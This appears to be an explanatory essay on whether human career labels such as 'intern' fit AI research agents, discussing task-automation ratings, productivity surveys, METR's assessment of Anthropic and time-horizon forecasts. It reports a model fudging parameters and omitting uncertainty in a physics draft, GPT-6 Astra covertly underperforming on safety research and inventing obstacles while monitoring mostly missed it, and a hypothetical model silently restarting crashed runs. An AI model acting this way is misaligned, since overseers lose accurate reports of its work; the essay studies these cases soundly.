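The small share of high-level planning is weak evidence about whether agents can plan. OpenAI measured it in tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces, and important decisions often take few words. Ruth's question about short documents saved Ben's project and would have been a tiny fraction of the text they wrote. OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is better evidence that agents aren't running the research.

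None of the figures directly tests whether OpenAI met its definition. It probably did, because a modest number of successes on longer tasks, with plenty of human help, would be enough. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and graded itself. An outside evaluator could have improved the measurement and grading, for instance by sampling tasks that take several days and recording every human intervention.

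### A list of tasks instead of a job title

A researcher's job combines many tasks, and an AI system may be excellent at some and poor at others. In June 2026 Epoch AI proposed tracking the tasks separately. The idea came from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations by the tasks people do in them. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers is too broad to be much use here. One of its tasks, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

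Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks across the six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The "run" phase, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large computing clusters working and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch listed two parts of a task separately if it thought AI would take them over at very different times. It also made finer distinctions among tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to try a training method on a larger scale, because people seem to disagree about how well AI does them.

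Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how much current AI systems automate it. The last column below applies the scale to an invented example, finding out why a training run crashed.

| Rating | AI's part in the work | Finding out why a run crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | None | A researcher does it all |
| 1, marginal | Occasional convenience | AI explains an error message |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI searches the logs for a cause the researcher suspects |
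| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | AI tests each cause the researcher suggests |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI finds the cause and proposes a repair for approval |
| 5, autonomous | Does it all with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, repairs the code and restarts the run |

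These ratings are more informative than the word "intern". A system that rates 4 for building code and 1 for choosing projects could save a laboratory a lot of time while being far from an independent researcher. The researcher OpenAI plans, which would work under human supervision, sounds like a 4 on most tasks, including those in the first phase.

Epoch admits that the ratings are subjective and that the list may have gaps, because its staff compiled it from earlier publications and brainstorming. The list also describes how people do research now. AI systems may not need to write memos to each other, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. Adding up the ratings would also be a problem, because tasks differ in importance. If AI led 55 of 60 tasks, the other five might be the decisions that the rest depend on.

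### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Using Epoch's 0 to 5 scale, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measures that could let the public follow what happens inside AI companies.

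"Led" means level 4, so a person still supervised the work and approved the result. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. None of the work reached level 5, but more than 90% was at level 3 or above. Subtracting the 26% at level 4 leaves about two thirds at level 3, where AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction, which is much closer to the usual idea of an intern.

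The sample is large and comes from real work, so it is more representative than a set of test tasks. Its weakness is that Claude judged how much credit Claude deserved. Even an unbiased model could overestimate its contribution, because work records may leave out a lot of supervision. If a researcher changes an agent's plan over lunch, the record may contain only the agent's successful second attempt. Having researchers independently rate a few hundred of the same tasks would show how large this error is.

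The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 once people can supervise it loosely instead of closely. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a moderate improvement could have moved a large number of them there within months.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Before Anthropic used these measures, its safety policy had a threshold that a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This is far more demanding than OpenAI's definition of an intern, because an entry-level researcher also has to deal with vague requests, half-finished code and other unplanned work.

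Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with new models. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included a staff survey. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has one too, along with two sets of automated tests that include tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler. By February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, most of the tests had become too easy for the models, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees to decide whether the new model had crossed the threshold.

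METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a survey that asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven chose the lowest option, "unlikely", which meant a chance of less than 50%. Anthropic contacted the five who had answered differently and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one whose view was unknown.

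METR thought these answers were weak evidence. Someone who saw a 45% chance of the model replacing a colleague would have chosen the same option as someone who saw no chance. In the survey's title and introduction, Anthropic told people that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model needed a higher safety classification, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only the answers that implied higher risk, so it would not have found out if three of the other eleven respondents had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

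METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but largely because of its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. It also objected more broadly that research could speed up dramatically before AI could do all of it, for example if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

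Anthropic later adopted a threshold based on how much AI speeds up its progress. This doesn't require judging whether a model could fill a particular job, but a company's rate of progress is also hard to measure.

### From faster staff to faster progress

One approach is to ask people how much more they get done with AI. Heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to a system card discussed in a forum thread started by wunan. A few very large reported gains raised the mean. Some participants in the thread doubted the numbers, partly because developers in an earlier METR trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

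Even accurate answers can mislead. In its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished between doing tasks faster and producing more value. A researcher who makes twenty extra graphs because an agent can draw each one in a minute has saved hours compared with drawing them by hand, but might never have made them without the agent.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under every standard economic model he tried, this would mean each researcher's total output had more than doubled. He assumed for this calculation that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

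Higher output per person doesn't speed up the company's progress by the same amount, because researchers also wait for experiments. If human work takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI makes that part *s* times as fast, a simple estimate is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

With *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 4, the project goes only 1.6 times as fast.

This helps explain a disagreement over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff said made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about 5-fold would probably be enough, and doubts that the true gain was anywhere near 4-fold. In the formula, Anthropic's figure corresponds to human work taking up 51% of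 the time, and Redwood's to 63%. Both percentages are plausible, so a fairly small disagreement about how research time is spent can change the required gain eightfold.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

An outside evaluator can avoid this conversion by measuring how fast the models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing and staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

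The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate depends partly on when the analyst decides the faster period began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports an earlier example from Anthropic's own analysis, in which progress became 1.86 times as fast if the faster period started at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it started at Opus 4.6, less than three months later. When only a few models come after the chosen date, one unusually good model can change the trend a lot. Including unreleased models helps with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating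 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and no lasting change in pace, but that this reading no longer works once the internal models are added.

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. But it's also possible that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do, in which case its own trend would be the better guide.

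How much of the faster progress is due to AI is even less certain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

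Readers can't check this reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence was missing, and it listed the kinds affected. The assessment therefore deserves more weight than a company's report on itself, but readers have to trust METR's judgement for much of it.

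It also differs from what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

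A doubled pace doesn't show what career stage the models have reached, because thousands of agents that each need detailed instructions could speed up a company as much as a few that can run projects alone.

### Grading a model by student year

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a research project in the last two weeks of December 2025. In an account published by Anthropic, he compared its work with what he would expect from a student at a given stage. In his department, first-year graduate students in theoretical physics mostly take courses. Second-years begin research on well-defined problems that are sure to work out and whose steps their adviser can check. More advanced students take on open-ended problems and choose their own direction.

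Schwartz deliberately picked a second-year problem he was confident he could solve himself. When electrons and positrons collide, physicists can describe the shape of the resulting spray of particles with a single number. The usual approximations for predicting how often each value occurs break down at one value, and he wanted a calculation that worked there. He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed. He then planned 102 tasks with help from three models and guided Claude through them using only written instructions.

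Three days later, Claude had a professional-looking 20-page draft. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the graphs match and left out part of the uncertainty in one graph because it looked too large. Worse, the central formula was wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to find this error, but Claude corrected the formula once he told it which part to derive again. Claude also couldn't identify which standard checks to run. When Schwartz named one, Claude finished it in about five minutes, while a student who didn't know how to do it might have taken two weeks.

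He concluded that the best models had reached the level of a first-year student around August 2025 and that of a second-year by December. He estimated that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, and one to two years with a second-year student. The work would have taken longer with a student presumably because much of the time goes into teaching. The comparison with a student shows how closely he had to check Claude's work, but it is a poor guide to how much time Claude saved him.

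This is one project, supervised by an expert who could recognise a wrong answer, and much stronger models have appeared since. Schwartz also based the first grade on coursework and the second on a research project, so the two grades don't establish a rate of progress. He still extrapolated that models would reach PhD or postdoc level around March 2027.

He thought the models lacked taste. Physics World reports that he and another physicist, Ginsberg, later independently predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. This forecast is much looser than the one of March 2027. Both could be right, because a student can earn a doctorate by answering a question the adviser chose.

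## Why human career stages and training times fit AI systems poorly

Schwartz called Claude a second-year student, which implies much that he never tested. A human second-year who can finish a well-defined calculation can normally also remember last week's meeting, and will be better at the job in a year. We can't safely assume either of an AI system. A career stage can therefore accurately describe a model's work on one project but mislead readers about its other abilities and whether it will improve.

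### What the same score means for a person and a model

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to different groups. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. If a test lacks this property, people from different groups who get the same score may differ in ability.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the idea with a simple model of one test item:

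score = *α* + *λ* × ability + random error

Here *α* is the expected score of someone with zero ability, and *λ* is how much the score rises with each extra point of ability. If either differs between two groups, the test works differently for them.

Suppose a debugging test is meant to indicate research ability, with both on ten-point scales. For people, the score at zero ability (*α*) and the points added per point of ability (*λ*) are both 1, so someone with a research ability of 5 scores about 6. An AI model has been trained far more on fixing code than on planning research, so its *α* is 4, and with the same research ability it scores 9. Anyone who reads that score on the human scale will think the model's research ability is 8. Its progress would still look right, because *λ* is the same for both. But if the model's *λ* were 2, its progress would look twice as fast as it was.

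Nobody can observe research ability directly, so researchers check whether answers to different questions correlate in the same way in people and in AI models. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues, who compared 56 language models with people on 29 psychological questionnaires. These questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agreed with one usually disagreed with the other, and the correlations between the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. Models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite, with correlations from +0.61 to +0.81, so their scores can't mean what a person's scores mean.

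Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving AI systems human tests and to develop tests designed for AI. That seems too strict for research tasks. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, but when a model repairs a program, the program works, whatever that implies about the model's other skills. Strict invariance is also hard to achieve among people. *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of cultural values does not meet this standard across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. Comparing AI systems with people can still be useful if researchers check the particular conclusion they want to draw.

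### Skills that come apart

Someone who can debug a training run has usually spent years running experiments, reading papers, planning studies and seeing promising results turn out to be mistakes. A debugging test therefore predicts many of their other skills. But a model can learn to debug from a huge number of faulty programs without ever planning a study. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcast host Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations.

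Schwartz saw this kind of gap when Claude finished a check in five minutes but couldn't work out which check to run. In *TASTE*, some models that lead general tests of AI agents did little better than guessing when choosing between research proposals. METR expects a model's time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same model might handle tasks that take people days in one kind of work but only minutes in another.

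Benchmark scores seem to suggest the opposite. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had taken the same twelve tests, covering areas such as academic knowledge, coding and paid professional work, and found that models that did well on one test generally did well on the others. The average correlation between tests was 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

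But a correlation shows only that models come in a similar order on two tests. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on debugging, and 10, 15 and 20 on choosing projects. The correlation is perfect, yet the best debugger is bad at choosing projects. A person who scored 90 on debugging might typically score 70 on choosing projects. The gap between the two skills would then be much larger in that model than in a a typical person, even though both skills rise together across the models.

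Scores on different tests may rise together partly because newer models have had more of every kind of training. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the models' general score. With the best-fitting statistical methods, three dimensions also predicted scores on a test left out of the analysis slightly better than one did, though one dimension predicted them better with some other methods. Even ordinary benchmarks may therefore measure more than one skill.

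A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the skill it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on reasoning tests often correlated with scores on tests of other abilities about as strongly as with each other. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, and according to Zhu, only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what their designers intended.

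The choice of tasks also matters more when skills are less correlated. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. If everyone who knew law also knew chemistry, this imbalance would hardly affect the ranking. But as Sühr and colleagues point out, a model with extra training in law can get a higher average score while being much worse at chemistry. METR (2026) likewise found that its trend in time horizons was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. A model that passes a mostly coding test of intern-level work may be far below an intern at everything else.

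### Learning on the job

Employers put up with an intern's slow start because the intern keeps what they learn. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI models don't keep what they learn, and that this is a major obstacle to using them as employees. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with jobs such as tidying up transcripts, and rated them five out of ten. They sometimes became useful after he corrected several paragraphs, but they lost what they had learned when the session ended.

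Patel compared teaching a deployed AI model to letting a child try the saxophone once, sending her away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next child. No child would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. A deployed model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed. The model can use notes from earlier sessions and any text that fits into the current one, and its developer can retrain it.

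Patel complained that a coding agent undid an improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replied that better notes and examples would solve much of the problem. A programmer would put the reason in a comment next to the code, and an agent could do the same. Mowshowitz added that companies spend years training some employees before making any money from them, while few have put comparable effort into adapting a model to one job.

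Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought retraining could work much like human learning. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning can adjust a model similarly. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree, and both were shrinking. Patel thought there was an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, put the date at the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up the necessary research.

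People at AI companies disagreed too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever shared Patel's view, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that AI companies were still trying to build skills into their models in advance, which would make little sense if models would soon learn as people do. But a company might reasonably build in skills while also working on that kind of learning, since customers want skills that work now.

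Keeping notes can help models improve a lot over a few attempts. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 invented text games with hidden and often strange rules. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch instead of by working hard. Models played each game five or ten times, and people played the same games. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average peak score of 80.1, compared with 84.3 for the top human result and 79.1 for the average of the top three. It also improved about as much as they did from early to later rounds. In a separate comparison, the older Claude Opus 5 improved with most ways of keeping notes, but not when it could keep nothing between rounds.

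But the games are short, while a job requires people to build on what they learned weeks ago. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer with 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on the earlier work. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would get almost the same results, at 46% and 24%. The results therefore show little sign that the agent improved as it went along, though later levels may be harder, which would hide some learning.

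Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) report larger gains in *Learning on the Job*, but they work for a company that makes the memory system they tested. Agents attempted 97 banking tasks four times each and wrote down a rule after each conversation. When they also received the correct steps after a failure, Mistral Large's success rate rose to 2.6 times its original level, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 25% to 40%. But the agents repeated the same tasks, so they could succeed by remembering the answers. Even with this help, Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes.

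In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Harrington, Saxena and colleagues argue that researchers concentrate too much on managing what a model can read and stopping it from forgetting, when the real aim is for models to become more competent as the world changes. This matters for comparisons with human careers because notes can record facts about a project well, such as Ruth's warning to Ben that the code cuts off long documents, but it is much harder to write down how she decided which four ideas to drop. Good notes might therefore cut an AI system's ramp-up time to almost nothing while leaving it as dependent as before on someone else to choose the question.

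### Many copies and sudden replacements

A laboratory can spend two years training one good intern, but a company that trains a good model can run thousands of copies of it, and what one copy learns can help the others. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read notes from Claude Sonnet 5's attempts, and Sonnet 5's rose by 7 points when it read notes from Mistral's. Patel thinks models able to learn on the job could combine the experience of every copy, so one AI system would in effect learn every job at once. The time it takes to train one person would then be a poor guide to how long it takes to train an AI workforce.

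Running more copies of an AI system won't necessarily finish a task sooner when each step depends on the last. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault.

Copies of a model may also make the same mistakes. If three people check a result and each independently misses 20% of errors, all three will miss a given error only 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model might all miss nearly the same 20%. A supervisor who treats them as three separate opinions will be too confident in the result.

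People also improve gradually, while their supervisor watches. A model improves mostly when its developer releases a new version, and two years of deployment don't give it two years' experience. Suppose Ruth has stopped checking for crashed training runs because her model always reports them. A new version may be better at nearly everything but occasionally restart a crashed run without telling her, so she has to start checking again. Kokotajlo expects this difference between people and models to shrink as developers move to retraining models every week and eventually every day, partly on data from real work.

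### Effort that depends on how someone describes the task

A model's results can also change with the stated purpose of the work, even when the difficulty stays the same. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on improving AI capabilities. Staff had also seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

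People also put less effort into work they dislike, and a bored intern may hide it, but a supervisor who knows the intern can often guess which jobs will be affected. When a model did this, OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it, and the company didn't find the exact cause. The drop in effort was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would trouble many people. OpenAI said an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases.

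This gap doesn't seem to be common to all AI systems, since the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially none. Still, a company that measured Astra's ability on capabilities research and then gave it comparable safety research would have got more than a third less work than it expected. A test of a model's research ability should therefore vary the stated purpose of the task as well as its difficulty.

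### Why human training times don't set the pace for AI

The years people take to become competent researchers are a poor guide to how long AI systems will take. People spend much of their careers waiting for jobs, applying for money and doing other things that a model doesn't have to do. Each generation of people also starts from scratch, whereas developers can build each model on what they learned from the last one.

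AI training also uses very different amounts of computation and data from human training. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs would soon use roughly 3,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. Models learn less from each example than people do, but they can make up for it with far more examples. The number of years a person takes to train is therefore a very poor guide to how long an AI system will need.

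Human experience does point to one real obstacle, which is that people take a long time to find out whether a project was worth choosing. A company could run a thousand projects at once and get a thousand results in six months, but only if it had enough computing power and a reliable way to judge which projects had been worth doing. Progress could be slow if people still had to make that judgement. Models might also learn some of that judgement from the written record of past research, though it leaves out most abandoned projects.

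### From three-day tasks to six-month projects

The opposite argument is that AI reached intern level quickly, so it will soon reach the later stages too. The speed is impressive. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a 50% time horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which is more than 14 doublings in seven years.

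OpenAI allowed itself 18 months to get from an automated intern to an automated researcher. Suppose the intern can do tasks that take a skilled person three working days, or 24 hours, and the researcher must handle a six-month project of about 1,000 hours. The time horizon then has to grow about 42-fold:

number of doublings = log₂(1,000 / 24) ≈ 5.4

Fitting 5.4 doublings into 18 months requires one every 3.3 months. The table shows how long other rates would take, counting from September 2026.

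| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Time to 1,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend for 2019–2025 | 38 months | November 2029 |
| 4.2 months | METR's trend since 2023 (129 days) | 23 months | Mid-2028 |
| 4 months | That trend, slightly faster | 22 months | Mid-2028 |
| 3.3 months | Needed to meet OpenAI's goal | 18 months | March 2028 |
| 3.0 months | METR's trend since 2023, sped up 1.4 times | 16 months | January 2028 |
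| 2.1 months | METR's trend since 2023, sped up 2 times | 11 months | August 2027 |

At METR's measured rate since 2023, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours a few months after OpenAI's date. The last two rows apply the speed-ups that METR estimated in its November assessment of Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR measured those speed-ups with an index of test scores, so time horizons may not have sped up by the same factor. OpenAI's schedule is plausible if judged only by the length of tasks AI systems can do.

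Changing the starting point can move these dates by a year. METR's times come from contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers when working on METR's own code. If OpenAI's "skilled researcher" already knows the project, the starting point could be off by two to four doublings, or 10 to 18 months at the current rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add about two doublings, or over eight months, because recent models' horizons at 80% have been about a quarter as long.

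There is also very little evidence about tasks that take people 1,000 hours. METR (2026) says in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original trend took contractors eight hours or less. Its newer set has 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others would take. A 1,000-hour project is more than a hundred times as long as an eight-hour task, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

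The most doubtful assumption is that a six-month research project is just a longer version of a three-day task. In a research project, somebody has to choose the question, notice two months in if it was the wrong one, and decide when the evidence is good enough. A system could reach a 1,000-hour horizon on well-specified tasks like METR's without being able to do any of this.

The calculation also leaves out supervision. A 1,000-hour project contains about 167 six-hour stretches. If half of them needed help, as over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks did, somebody would have to step in more than 80 times, or about three times a week for six months. Many doctoral students get less attention than that from their advisers. To match a competent researcher, the system would have to complete longer tasks and need far less help per hour of work, and there is no published trend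 for help per hour.

### The case for keeping career labels

Career labels still have a practical advantage because most people know roughly how to work with an intern. They would explain the task, expect questions and check the result before relying on it. A manager can't work this out from a time horizon of 24 hours. Willison reports that in October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested thinking of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire" and asking when you would prefer to have it do the work. To answer, a manager has to consider reliability, memory and communication together, and few benchmarks test all three at once.

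People mean different things by "research intern," so two people could agree on everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it is one. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI's announcement met one forecasting question's definition of an automated research intern. The question required an "autonomous" system, while OpenAI had promised one that worked under human direction.

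A new scale for AI systems may still rest on the assumptions behind human careers. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes five tiers, each requiring all the abilities below it. Systems in the lowest tier learn by fixed rules, those in the fourth can design investigations into a problem someone else supplies, and those in the top tier choose their own research problems. The paper places current agents in the lowest tier, with early signs of the second. Yet the best models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests already design good experiments for problems they are given, which is a large part of the fourth tier. A scale that assumes skills develop in a fixed order will misplace a system that learns them in a different order.

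"Intern" is a reasonable shorthand for how to delegate a particular kind of work to an AI system, as long as the tasks, the success rate and the help the system gets are also specified. It is a bad basis for a forecast, because a deployed model won't become a researcher just through time on the job, as an intern may.

### Measures that might carry over better

Supervision per unit of work is a more promising basis for comparison. It is the number of hours a supervisor spends on a set of tasks, divided by the number of hours a skilled researcher would have needed to produce the usable results. Suppose an intern and an AI system each attempt ten tasks that would take a skilled researcher 24 hours each. The intern finishes five and takes 60 hours of the supervisor's time, a ratio of 0.5. The system finishes seven and takes 42 hours, a ratio of 0.25.

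| | Usable work | Supervision | Supervision per hour of usable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | 5 × 24 = 120 hours | 60 hours | 30 minutes |
| AI system | 7 × 24 = 168 hours | 42 hours | 15 minutes |

An hour of the supervisor's time means the same thing in both rows, so comparing them doesn't require deciding whether the system thinks like an intern. The supervision figure rightly includes time spent on failed tasks. Epoch's automation ratings could show which phases of research still need the most help. Unlike the net-value formula, which helps decide whether to delegate a task, this ratio could track progress from year to year. It would approach zero as a person or system became independent.

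A careless supervisor can lower the ratio by checking less, and a company could lower it by giving the system only easy tasks. To make the comparison fair, researchers would have to assign the same kinds of tasks at random to interns and AI systems, use the same supervisors for both, and count the time spent fixing mistakes found months later. They should also record what each intervention was for, since resetting a password is a much smaller intervention than replacing the research question.

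Blind review of finished projects would catch some of what a careless supervisor missed. Reviewers would judge whether each project was sound and worth doing, without knowing whether an intern, an experienced researcher or an AI system had done it. Automatic tests can't replace this review. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, because the code was poor quality or ignored the project's conventions.

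The reviews would take a lot of work. If reviewers approved 70% of researchers' projects and 50% of an AI system's, a study would need about 90 projects from the researchers and 90 from the AI system to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers might also recognise a model's writing style, so someone would have to rewrite all the reports in the same style. Reviewers also couldn't tell who had rescued a project halfway through, so the study would need supervision records as well.

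Even these measures might not work equally well for people and AI systems. A person who needs little help with three-day tasks probably needs only moderate help with a month-long project, but an AI system might need a great deal. Researchers could test this by recording how much supervision interns and AI systems need on short tasks and then on a longer project. If supervision on the short tasks predicted supervision on the longer project equally well for both groups, the measure would be as useful for AI systems as for people. Otherwise, only a trial on long projects could show whether a system was ready to run one.
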